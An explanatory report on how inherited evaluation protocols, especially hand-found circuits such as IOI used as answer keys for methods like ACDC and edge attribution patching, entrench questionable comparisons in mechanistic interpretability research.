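# How inherited evaluation protocols entrench questionable comparisons in interpretability research

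## What an evaluation protocol is and why researchers copy one

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network turns an input into an output by studying the computations inside it. Researchers have proposed many methods for finding such explanations, and they use tests to rank these methods. The evaluation protocol for a test consists of the task, the model, the answer that counts as correct, the way of intervening on the model, the metric and the methods being compared. Many protocols are inherited, meaning that researchers adopt them mainly because earlier papers used them. If an inherited protocol has a flaw, every paper that copies it repeats the flaw, and a doubtful ranking of methods can look well supported just because many papers report it.

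### Transformers, circuits and ablation

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current AI assistants. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, the logit, for every token that might come next. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Between input and output the model holds a list of numbers, its activations, for each token position, and every layer updates that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the two kinds of component that do the updating. Attention heads mainly move information from one position to another. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) transform the information at each position separately. Both add their output to the running list, so the state after layer $\ell$ is a sum:

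$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{attention}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

Here $h_0$ encodes the input tokens. Because nothing overwrites the earlier terms, each component can read the output of any earlier component. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to a later one.

The standard example in the field is a small grammatical task, indirect object identification (IOI). The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does this task. Their explanation was a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to its discoverers, carries out one task. The circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads and follows a procedure a person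 might use: find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. Other heads pass this information to the end of the sentence, where they steer the name mover heads away from "John". The name mover heads then copy "Mary" into the output.

To test a claim like this, researchers switch off the components outside the circuit and see whether the remainder still does the task. They do it by ablation, which replaces a component's signal with something that lacks the relevant information. There are several candidates for that something:

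- Zero ablation puts in zeros. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the signal's usual average level, which is perhaps why Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it.
- Mean ablation puts in an average over other prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same wording but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". The average keeps what these sentences share (a name comes next) and loses what varies (which name).
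- Resample ablation puts in the signal that the model produces on one altered prompt of this sort.

The faithfulness of a circuit is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output. For IOI the usual yardstick is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, and faithfulness is the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers:

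$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{logit difference of the circuit}}{\text{logit difference of the full model}} \times 100$$

With invented numbers:

The full model gives "Mary" a logit of 16 and "John" a logit of 12, so the logit difference is 4. The circuit alone gives "Mary" 14 and "John" 11, so its logit difference is 3 and its faithfulness is 3/4, or 75%.

The real figures are averages over many sentences. GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the circuit of Wang and colleagues falls short of it by 0.46, so it scores 87%. A score can exceed 100% if the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does, or fall below zero if the circuit favours the wrong name. The formula has variants. Wang and colleagues used the gap of 0.46 as their measure and gave the percentage to explain it. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger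 and colleagues (2025) first subtract a baseline, the logit difference with every component ablated, from both the numerator and the denominator. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the score is also highly sensitive to the kind of ablation.

Heads and MLP layers are coarse units, and even a single neuron inside an MLP layer often responds to several unrelated concepts. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find better units. It is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises

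$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ its reconstruction and $z$ the list of feature strengths. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second rewards leaving most features at zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. On the IOI sentence one would hope to find, say, a feature that becomes active when a name repeats. Researchers have no direct way to check that the dictionary holds the features the model really uses. They score SAEs by proxy metrics instead, measurable quantities such as reconstruction error that stand in for a quality nobody can measure.

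### The six parts of a protocol

The IOI test of Wang and colleagues breaks down as follows.

| Part | What it settles | In the IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The behaviour and the prompts | Sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects |
| Model | The network under study | GPT-2 small |
| Reference answer | What counts as correct | The full model's mean logit difference, 3.56 |
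| Intervention | How information is removed, and where | Mean ablation of attention heads outside the circuit; MLP layers stay intact |
| Metric | How the result becomes a number | Faithfulness, alongside two further criteria |
| Baselines | What the result has to beat | A simpler, "naïve" circuit |

Leaving any of the six unspecified can change the result. For example, three sources give different figures for how well GPT-2 small does a task that has the same name in each. Wang and colleagues report that the model prefers the right name in 99.3% of cases. The MIB benchmark gives 92%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of the prompts on which the model fails, gives 79.7% and treats about 80% as normal. Wang and colleagues only checked whether "Mary" outscores "John", whereas the MIB figure comes from letting the model generate its answer, so every other word in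 the vocabulary competes too. The benchmark also uses its own set of sentences.

Whether the baseline, the naïve circuit, does better than the full circuit depends on the metric. The naïve circuit leaves out, among others, the heads that push against the right answer and the backup heads that take over when the name movers fail. Wang and colleagues give its faithfulness score as 0.1 and call that comparable to the full circuit's 0.46. But they define the score as a gap, so lower is better, and the naïve circuit does better on faithfulness alone. They argue for the full circuit on a different criterion, completeness, which measures whether a circuit and the model still behave alike after the same components are knocked out of both. The naïve circuit did worse on completeness under random knockouts and under knockouts of whole classes of heads. When the researchers searched for damaging knockouts,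 both circuits did about equally badly.

Later papers often fill the reference row with the 26-head circuit itself instead, treating it as the answer a new method should recover. A published circuit used this way is a reference circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced the search algorithm ACDC, judged ACDC's success by comparing its results with earlier interpretability work of this kind.

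### Why interpretability researchers rely on precedent

Anyone can check an image classifier's answer by looking at the photograph. The label they write down, such as "cat", doesn't depend on the classifier. Some of these labels are wrong, but a second person can look at the same photograph and correct them.

A trained language model comes with no such label for its inner workings. An automatic procedure produces its weights, and nobody wrote down the algorithm they implement. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) explain in *InterpBench* that nobody can validate an evaluation protocol on the models of interest. Validation would require checking that the protocol separates true circuits from false ones, and nobody knows the true circuits of those models.

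One way around this is to trust circuits that people have worked out by hand, which Gupta and colleagues call resource-intensive and possibly unreliable. Another is to build models with a known mechanism. Tracr compiles short programs directly into a transformer's weights, so the correct explanation is certain, but most of the resulting network's weights and activations are zero, which is unusual. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained 86 more natural-looking transformers to contain prescribed circuits, including a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The correct circuits are known for those 86 models, but they can't settle what happens inside GPT-2 small. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) likewise cautions that findings from Tracr's synthetic transformers may not hold for naturally trained ones.

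There may not be a single correct explanation to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They checked every sub-network and found many different circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without error. Each circuit also had several valid interpretations of what its neurons were doing. Networks this small are weak evidence about large language models, but the result shows that a perfect score doesn't necessarily identify a single mechanism.

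So an author can't show that a new method works by checking it against the truth about the model, but can use the test that earlier authors and reviewers accepted.

### Comparability and its limits

Researchers have a good reason to use the same test as earlier work. Suppose one group evaluates its method with zero ablation on one set of sentences and gets 80%, while another group uses mean ablation on different sentences and gets 70%. The gap may come from the methods or from the tests, and readers can't tell which. If both groups use the same protocol, the gap can't come from a difference in tests.

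In surveys of their own field, interpretability researchers complain that studies share evaluation protocols too rarely. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, found that most studies devise their own evaluations and compare their methods only with similar ones. Two years later, Barez and colleagues still called the lack of standardised evaluation a persistent challenge, and added that many papers omit simple baselines such as random activations or individual neurons. When Miller and colleagues tabulated the ablation procedures of seven earlier studies, no two were the same.

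Researchers can copy too much from earlier work and still be inconsistent, because they can copy the most visible parts of a protocol and improvise the rest. IOI is among the most studied tasks in the field and GPT-2 small among the most studied models, but the intervention changes from paper to paper, so the scores look comparable when they aren't.

Even a complete copy of a protocol supports only the claim that method B beats method A on the test originally used for A. The claim that B is better at finding a model's mechanisms needs a separate argument that the score tracks how well a method finds them. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues make the point in a footnote about machine translation, where they note that a standard automatic metric need not be representative of human judgments. Copying replaces justification when researchers support the stronger claim only by saying that earlier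 work used the same test. This risk is greater when the inherited item began as a conjecture, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the confusion of hypotheses with conclusions as commonplace in the field.

Researchers can copy a protocol and still give independent reasons for using it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* uses IOI partly to compare its findings with earlier work, but it also gives reasons that would hold if no one had used the task before: the model gets some prompts right and others wrong, the answer is a single token, and the template varies in controlled ways. Mueller and colleagues took a different approach with MIB, choosing two of its four tasks because researchers had studied them extensively and the other two because researchers had not. They reasoned that methods can be tuned to a narrow set of familiar tasks.

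### Scores, rankings and conclusions

A flaw in a protocol can do three kinds of damage, and a critic who demonstrates one has not thereby demonstrated the others.

A flaw in the protocol may change the scores without changing which method ranks higher. Say methods A and B find circuits with faithfulness of 87% and 75%, and after someone repairs the protocol the figures are 80% and 68%. The published numbers were wrong, but anyone who chose A over B still chose correctly. Running a single method under both versions of the protocol is enough to detect this change in scores.

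Repairing the protocol may change the ranking of methods. If the repaired figures are 70% for A and 78% for B, researchers have been building on the weaker method. Showing a change in ranking takes more work, because researchers have to run every method in the comparison under both the original and the repaired protocol, with settings that give each method a fair chance.

Or it may change the conclusion about the model, in this case what GPT-2 small does when it completes the sentence with "Mary". Miller and colleagues argue that a different way of measuring faithfulness might have led Wang and colleagues to a different circuit, and therefore a different underlying algorithm. This is a claim about what could have happened, and establishing it would take a rival circuit and evidence for preferring it that doesn't depend on the disputed metric.

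A conclusion can be unsupported even when the ranking holds. In the XOR networks, every score was correct and the perfect circuits tied, but a researcher who had found only one of them and announced it as the mechanism would have had no grounds for choosing it over the others. Similarly, a uniform drop in scores from 87% to 40% would leave the order of methods unchanged, but the results would no longer support the claim that a circuit accounts for most of the behaviour.

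## How hand-found circuits became the answer key

The circuits that later papers use as reference answers began as explanations of particular behaviours. Wang and colleagues offered the IOI circuit as evidence that people can work out a mechanism inside a language model. They compared such studies to model organisms in biology, which are narrow cases that may teach something general. They did not propose the circuit as a test for other methods. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues used the IOI circuit and a few others as the answers when they tested whether their search algorithm, ACDC, found the right circuits.

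### Finding the IOI circuit by hand

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Their main tool was path patching, which measures how much one component directly affects another. They ran GPT-2 small on an IOI sentence and on the same sentence with three unrelated names. Then they reran the original sentence, replacing one attention head's direct signal to the output with its signal from the altered sentence and keeping every other head's original signal. If the logit difference fell sharply, the head's normal signal was helping the model favour the right name. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 stood out. Replacing the signal from two other heads made the model favour the right name more strongly.

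The researchers then asked what the three heads do. On average the heads put 59% of their attention on the name that should come next, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads name movers, then looked for heads that change where the name movers attend and found four. Next they looked for the heads that feed those four, and continued in this way towards the start of the sentence.

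This procedure nearly missed part of the mechanism. When the researchers knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, describing the selection as arbitrary and noting that it makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

The finished circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference, but Wang and colleagues admitted several gaps. They didn't study the MLP layers, although knocking out all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task. They couldn't explain why the four heads that steer the name movers attend where they do, and for lack of time they skipped some checks on the heads that detect repeated names. In their hardest completeness test, a search for damaging knockouts, they found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model 3.09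 apart in logit difference, nearly as much as the intact model's logit difference of 3.56.

Two more hand-found circuits followed within months. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a number above 32. The last MLP layers in their circuit raise the probability of the later years. Heimersheim and Janiak described the Docstring circuit in the post *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*. Their model reads a Python function and predicts which argument its documentation will describe next. They warned that the circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance.

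### How ACDC searches for a circuit

Conmy had worked on the IOI circuit and wanted to automate the procedure. In an early post, Conmy, in *Automatic patching for discovering circuits*, described a prototype that starts at the output, patches each incoming connection and keeps those that change the logit difference by more than a set amount. ACDC refines this idea:

1. Start with every edge in place and order the components from the output back to the input.
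2. Take the next component and pick one edge that carries a signal into it.
3. Apply resample ablation to that edge.
4. Measure how far the circuit's predictions now lie from the full model's. If the distance has grown by less than a threshold $\tau$, leave the edge out. Otherwise put it back.
5. Repeat for the component's other incoming edges, then move on to the next component, until none remain.

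The distance in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's probabilities $G$ and the circuit's probabilities $H$ for the next token:

$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) = \sum_{y} G(y)\,\log\frac{G(y)}{H(y)}$$

The KL divergence between the circuit's and the full model's output distributions is zero when they give every token the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. Conmy and colleagues preferred it to the logit difference because a search can push the logit difference too far. When they used another search method to maximise the logit difference, they got circuits with values as large as 20, far above the full model's. A difference of 20 makes the right name roughly 500 million times as probable as the wrong one.

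Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the circuit's divergence is 0.10. Removing edge A raises the divergence by 0.02, to 0.12. This increase is below the threshold, so A is left out of the circuit. Removing edge B as well would raise the divergence by another 0.18, to 0.30, so B is kept.

Because the rule tests only the latest rise in divergence, small rises can add up. A hundred removals that each raise the divergence by 0.04 would all pass, and together they would raise it by 4. Conmy had already described a related weakness in the prototype. If five heads each add 1 to the output and the threshold is 2, the search removes all five and returns nothing, even though together they produce the behaviour.

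Backup mechanisms are also a problem for ACDC. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output. ACDC removed the first head it tested, because the other could still produce the output, and then kept the second, so it found only half of the mechanism. The IOI circuit's backup heads create the same kind of redundancy. ACDC also tends to discard heads that push against the right answer. On IOI, one run returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found, but none of the heads that lower the right name's logit. With a much lower threshold, ACDC included those heads, along with many that aren't in the hand-made circuit.

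### Scoring a search against earlier circuits

To compare ACDC with other methods, Conmy and colleagues treated circuit discovery as binary classification. Each edge in the model is either in the "canonical" circuit from earlier work or outside it, and a search method in effect predicts which. An edge that the method includes is a true positive if it is in the canonical circuit and a false positive if it isn't.

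How many edges a method returns depends on its threshold, so a single run is weak evidence of how well it works. The researchers ran ACDC at many thresholds and plotted a point for each run. The vertical axis shows the share of reference edges ACDC found, and the horizontal axis shows the share of non-reference edges it wrongly included. The line through these points is the ROC curve, and the area under it, called the AUC, is the recovery score.

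If a method ranks the edges from most to least important, the AUC has a simple meaning. Pair every edge inside the reference circuit with every edge outside it, and count how often the inside edge ranks higher:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{correctly ordered pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose a method ranks five edges, and the first and third are in the reference circuit. There are 2 × 3 = 6 ways to pair an edge inside the circuit with one outside it. The first edge ranks above all three outside edges, and the third ranks above two of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

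A method can get a high AUC and still return a poor circuit when the reference circuit contains only a small share of the model's edges. Conmy and colleagues' version of the IOI circuit has 1,041 of the model's 32,923 edges. A method that found all 1,041 and wrongly included only 5% of the rest would have an AUC of at least 0.95. But it would include about 1,600 wrong edges, so most of the circuit it returned would be wrong.

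### The 2023 results

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods, which they adapted for the comparison. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, rewarding both accuracy and small size. Head importance scoring uses gradients to estimate how much removing each component would hurt performance, then keeps the highest-scoring ones. They tested the methods on the three hand-found circuits and two tiny transformers compiled with Tracr. One of these transformers computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x", and the other reverses a list.

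| Reference circuit | ACDC, resample ablation | Subnetwork probing, resample ablation | Head importance, resample ablation | ACDC, zero ablation | Subnetwork probing, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.868 | 0.888 | 0.239 | 0.226 | 0.702 |
| Greater-Than | 0.883 | 0.820 | 0.279 | 0.276 | 0.163 |
| Docstring | 0.434 | 0.937 | 0.183 | 0.585 | 0.428 |
| Compiled, share of "x" | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.561 |
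| Compiled, list reversal | 0.200 | 0.416 | 0.656 | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| Average | 0.596 | 0.692 | 0.407 | 0.617 | 0.509 |

Conmy and colleagues recommend resample ablation, but with that setting their own method came second on average and failed on both compiled models, the only two cases where the correct circuit was known. With zero ablation, the method recovered both compiled circuits perfectly. Conmy and colleagues didn't find that surprising, because these models already contain many zeros.

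Zero ablation also reverses the average ranking of ACDC and subnetwork probing. ACDC scores 0.617 and subnetwork probing 0.509 with zeros, compared with 0.596 and 0.692 under the other kind of ablation. The reversal depends on including the compiled models, since subnetwork probing leads under both kinds of ablation on the three hand-found circuits alone. Both methods do much worse on those circuits with zeros. For head importance, the paper lists the same figures to the third decimal under both ablations, even though the formula changes, so both sets of figures may come from the same runs.

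The results also depend on which quantity the search is meant to preserve. When Conmy and colleagues replaced KL divergence with each task's own metric, ACDC's AUC on Docstring rose from 0.434 to 0.972, ahead of subnetwork probing, but it fell from 0.883 to 0.461 on Greater-Than and from 0.868 to 0.589 on IOI.

The paper's abstract gives a more flattering result. On Greater-Than, ACDC rediscovered all five types of component in the hand-made circuit, and people had already found all 68 edges it selected. But the reference circuit has 262 edges, so the run found about a quarter of them. The run also used the task's own metric, with which ACDC's AUC over the whole range of thresholds was 0.461, so the method can look good at one well-chosen threshold even though its results are poor overall.

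A year later, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) repeated the averages of 0.596 and 0.692 in their course notes, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, and called ACDC's results relatively poor. That verdict is fair if the hand-found circuits are correct.

### How far the reference circuits could be trusted

Conmy and colleagues themselves warned that circuits found by people probably include edges that don't matter and miss some that do, so the "ground-truth" is not fully reliable. They also noted that the results depend on the altered prompts. Conmy had remarked earlier that there is "a lot of freedom" in choosing these. If an altered IOI prompt still repeated a name, for instance, the signal for that repetition would survive the ablation, and the edges carrying it could look unimportant.

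How the reference circuits were built gives more reason for doubt. Wang and colleagues had identified heads and the general routes between groups of heads, but the new test required individual edges. Conmy and colleagues therefore connected every head in one group to every head in the next, and added all the connections between these heads and the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues hadn't investigated. The resulting IOI circuit had 1,041 edges. For Greater-Than, the original circuit included so many connections into the middle layers that they would have made up more than half of the total, so the researchers kept only those from the early MLP layers and called this a compromise.

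The reference circuit also includes eight backup heads that were chosen arbitrarily. Other selections behave almost identically, so the choice does little harm to an explanation of IOI, but a method scored against this circuit loses points for picking a different, equally good backup head.

The Docstring circuit has the most serious problem. Heimersheim and Janiak had suggested which edges matter most but had no software to test them, and Conmy and colleagues built their 37-edge reference from those suggestions. When they ran this circuit on its own, its logit difference was −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so on average it gives a wrong argument name a higher logit than the right one. A 98-edge circuit that ACDC had found scored 0.32. A method could therefore score lower on this test for finding a circuit that does the task better than the reference does. The other two references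 came closer to the full model's performance. The IOI reference kept 79% of the full model's logit difference (3.24 of 4.11), and the Greater-Than reference scored 72% on its task metric, compared with 84% for the full model.

The test may also favour ACDC, because ACDC automates much of the procedure that produced the IOI circuit. Any advantage this gave ACDC wasn't enough for it to beat subnetwork probing, which works quite differently. The projects also shared researchers. Conmy worked on both IOI and ACDC, Heimersheim on both Docstring and ACDC, and Variengien on both IOI and Greater-Than. This overlap meant the authors knew the weaknesses of the reference circuits well, which may be why they stated them so openly.

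Later accounts often leave the doubts out. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* describes IOI as a task that Wang and colleagues introduced "as a tractable benchmark", although they had presented a case study. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which the language model GPT-5 lists the circuit's "canonical heads" and credits the work to Anthropic rather than to the researchers at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley who found the circuit. GPT-5 gives two heads as canonical examples of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. Wang and colleagues had labelled one of the two "fuzzy" because its attention pattern was hard to interpret.

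### A second test without an answer key

Conmy and colleagues also ran a test that needs no reference circuit and measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour for its size. They plotted each circuit's divergence from the model against its number of edges. A method does well if no other method finds a circuit that is both smaller and closer to the model.

They tried this on induction, where the model completes a repeated pattern by predicting "B" after "A B … A". The network had two layers and 305 edges, and nobody had a ground-truth circuit for it. ACDC's lead again depended on the kind of ablation. With zero ablation, ACDC found 15 of the 19 best circuits. With resample ablation, ACDC and subnetwork probing each found 9 of the 21 best, and head importance scoring found 3.

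A small circuit that matches the model may still be an accident of the search. To check for this, the researchers made "reset" networks by shuffling weights within each attention layer and biases within each MLP layer. Shuffling destroys the network's ability to do the task but roughly preserves statistics such as the typical size of its activations. A reset network therefore contains no circuit for the task, and a method that finds one there would probably also report spurious components in a normal network.

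Atkinson and Prakash report that subnetwork probing and head importance scoring seemed to find circuits with low loss in the reset networks, whereas ACDC did not. This reverses the order of ACDC and subnetwork probing in the main comparison. Conmy and colleagues advised against zero ablation because the methods found false circuits more easily with it, but it was the only setting in which ACDC had recovered the compiled circuits.

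The reset test can show that a method invents circuits, but it can't confirm that a circuit found in a working model is the right one. The reset test also gives curves to compare, while the reference test gives one number per method. Atkinson thought ACDC had become well known less for its algorithm than for the idea that researchers can automate circuit discovery and check the results against ground-truth circuits. By the time of the course notes, the developers of edge attribution patching, a faster method, had already compared its output with the same three hand-found circuits.

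## How later papers took over the test, and why copying pays

Arthur Conmy, who had helped design ACDC's test, was among the first researchers to reuse it. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) proposed a faster search method called edge attribution patching (EAP). They scored it against the hand-found circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, using the earlier results "as a ground truth". They left out the two compiled Tracr models, whose correct circuits are known, and gave no reason. Later papers that adopted the test also left out the Tracr models, and so inherited only the hand-found circuits, which Conmy and colleagues had warned about.

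### How edge attribution patching works

ACDC replaces one edge's signal at a time and runs the model again for each. EAP estimates the effect of every replacement from two forward runs, one on the normal prompt and one on the altered prompt, plus one backward run. The backward run computes gradients, the rates at which the logit difference (or another metric $L$) would change if each signal changed slightly. For an edge with signal $e$, the estimated effect is

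$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{altered}} - e_{\text{normal}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{normal}}}$$

EAP ranks the edges by the size of this estimate, ignoring its sign, and keeps those at the top.

Suppose an edge carries the value 2 on the normal prompt and 5 on the altered one, and the gradient is −0.4. EAP estimates that replacing 2 with 5 would lower the logit difference by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. If the effect levels off as the value rises towards 5, the logit difference might really fall by only 0.6, half the estimate.

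Syed and colleagues found errors of about this size. On Docstring, where the model is small enough to patch every edge directly, EAP's estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects and correlated weakly with them ($R^2 = 0.27$). EAP still had the highest AUC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the third. The researchers were surprised that a rough approximation to patching could outperform ACDC, which patches exactly. One possible reason is that EAP scores each edge in the intact model, whereas whether ACDC keeps an edge depends on what it has already removed. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept worked better than EAP alone.

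EAP is clearly faster than ACDC, but Syed and colleagues exaggerate the difference when they write that the number of ACDC runs grows exponentially with the number of components. A graph of $n$ components has at most $n(n-1)/2$ edges, so the number of runs grows roughly with the square of $n$.

They did keep the warning about the answer key. Under limitations, they note that "human-found circuits are imperfect", which adds noise to the measurement, and that nobody can use the test on a task people don't yet understand. "Noise" may be too mild a word. Random errors tend to cancel out over many circuits, but this test has only three, and the same few people built the edge-level versions of all of them. If those people made the same kind of mistake each time, averaging wouldn't remove it.

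### Whether ACDC had beaten subnetwork probing

Syed and colleagues concluded that EAP "outperforms all previous methods for circuit discovery" without running subnetwork probing or head importance scoring themselves. They reasoned that ACDC had already outperformed both, and that EAP recovered circuits about as well as ACDC with far less compute. But subnetwork probing ranked ahead of ACDC in the averages that Atkinson and Prakash repeated.

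Part of the contradiction arises because the results in the ACDC paper, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, differ between versions. The version that cites the EAP paper gives ACDC an AUC of 0.982 on Docstring with KL divergence and resample ablation, while the other gives 0.434. The averages below, over the three hand-found circuits, use the AUCs from the version that cites EAP.

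| Ablation | What the search tries to preserve | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | Full output (KL divergence) | 0.901 | 0.855 | 0.762 |
| Resample | The task's own metric | 0.674 | 0.820 | 0.788 |
| Zero | Full output (KL divergence) | 0.715 | 0.359 | 0.763 |
| Zero | The task's own metric | 0.622 | 0.505 | 0.788 |

The statement in the EAP paper is correct for resample ablation with KL divergence, the setting that Conmy and colleagues recommend, where ACDC comes first. It is wrong if the task's own metric replaces KL divergence, because subnetwork probing then leads by a wide margin. EAP itself has to use the task's own metric. KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing has been ablated, so its gradient there is zero and every edge would get a score of zero.

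EAP also beat the KL version of ACDC on two of the three tasks, which gives the conclusion about subnetwork probing some indirect support. Running subnetwork probing alongside EAP would have tested that conclusion directly.

In the main text, Conmy and colleagues call ACDC "the optimal algorithm" overall, partly on the grounds that it did best on the compiled list-reversal model, but their table lists 0.200 for ACDC on that task and 0.577 for head importance scoring. In an appendix, they write that the results "paint a mixed picture" of whether ACDC or subnetwork probing is better. Later authors repeated the more favourable verdict.

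### From imperfect answer key to reliable reference

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, described IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring as "three standard evaluation tasks". Their method, CD-T, splits each signal into the part that comes from a chosen component and the part that doesn't, then tracks both parts through the rest of the network. They compared it with ACDC and EAP but left out pruning methods, the family that includes subnetwork probing and head importance scoring. One reason they gave was that ACDC had already outperformed pruning, although that comparison was unsettled.

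CD-T averaged an AUC of 97% and cut the running time from hours to seconds. Hsu and colleagues scored whole attention heads instead of edges, so the 97% isn't comparable with ACDC's AUCs for edges, but they also reran ACDC and EAP on heads. They attribute CD-T's lead to its finding the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. Since the choice of backup heads was arbitrary, part of the lead may depend on the least certain part of the answer key.

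Hsu and colleagues called the hand-found circuits an "imperfect reference standard" and also measured faithfulness, on which those circuits did better than CD-T's or EAP's circuits of the same size. This supports the references, at least for whole heads, but it doesn't cover the individual edges that Conmy and colleagues had to reconstruct.

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, found circuits by adding noise to every component and learning which ones must stay clean for the model to keep its output. They followed ACDC's procedure closely, down to the heading "Grounded in Previous Work" and the way of drawing the ROC curve, but they didn't repeat its warning about the reference circuits. Their method led on IOI and lost to ACDC on Greater-Than. They suggested that Greater-Than is harder to learn because it has many correct answers, and didn't discuss whether a faulty reference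 could also have produced the loss. It may not have, because ACDC's small sets of heads also reproduced the model's behaviour on Greater-Than better than theirs did.

*S3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, posted September 2026, copyright 2027) calls the IOI circuit a "reliable reference". In their main comparison, the researchers disable the components that a method selects and measure how far the model's accuracy falls, which doesn't require a reference circuit. They also report what percentage of the IOI circuit each method recovers when it may select 50, 100, 150 or 200 components.

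This recovery percentage has a problem that comes from the original study. Zheng and colleagues let methods select single MLP neurons as well as attention heads, but the IOI circuit contains only heads. A method that selects neurons the model uses therefore fills part of its quota with components that can't count toward recovery. Zheng and colleagues write that 100% recovery is out of reach because there are so many candidates, but even a selection of 50 could include all 26 heads.

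They also cite *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* for the point that structurally different circuits can be functionally equivalent. If so, a method can miss some of the 26 heads and still find a circuit that works equally well.

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library released in July 2026. It offers 13 search methods and 16 built-in tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than. Its six standard diagnostics check properties such as faithfulness and whether a circuit stays the same when the prompts change, but none compares a circuit with a published one. IOI still has a larger role than the other tasks, since seven of the 13 methods have been validated only on GPT-2 and IOI.

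| Work | Tasks | Answer key | Reason or description | Warning about hand-found circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syed and colleagues | IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring | Edges of the published circuits | "as a ground truth" | Kept |
| Hsu and colleagues | IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring | Heads of the published circuits | "three standard evaluation tasks" | Kept |
| Bian and colleagues | IOI, Greater-Than | Heads of the published circuits | "for fair comparison with previous work" | Absent |
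| Seth and colleagues | 16 built-in tasks | None | IOI prompt pairs are "freely available" | Not needed; they warn about faithfulness scores |
| Zheng and colleagues | IOI, acronyms | Heads of the published circuits | "reliable reference" | Absent |

Four papers with an answer key are too few to establish a trend, but they show how a warning can get lost. Each new group could cite a precedent for the test, and did that instead of arguing for it.

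### The check that nobody took over

Conmy and colleagues also ran their methods on reset networks, whose shuffled weights leave no circuit to find. None of the four papers that reused the answer key includes this check among its main experiments, and CircuitKIT's diagnostics don't include it either.

The check would have been especially useful for EAP. Conmy and colleagues note that their version of head importance scoring is the same as attribution patching except for an absolute value, so EAP is close to an edge-by-edge version of head importance scoring. That method had fit reset networks when used with zero ablation. EAP uses resample ablation, so it may not share the problem, but Syed and colleagues didn't test for it.

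Several later papers compare their circuits with random ones instead. Hsu and colleagues report that their circuits are "80% more faithful" than random circuits, but their statistical test supports a different claim, that their circuits are more faithful than at least 80% of the random ones. For IOI and Greater-Than, this held for random circuits up to about 60% of the model's size.

A random-circuit comparison shows that a method picks components in a working model better than chance, but not whether it would also produce a convincing circuit in a network that has none. A flexible enough search could beat random selection in both networks.

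### Published circuits as a test for AI agents

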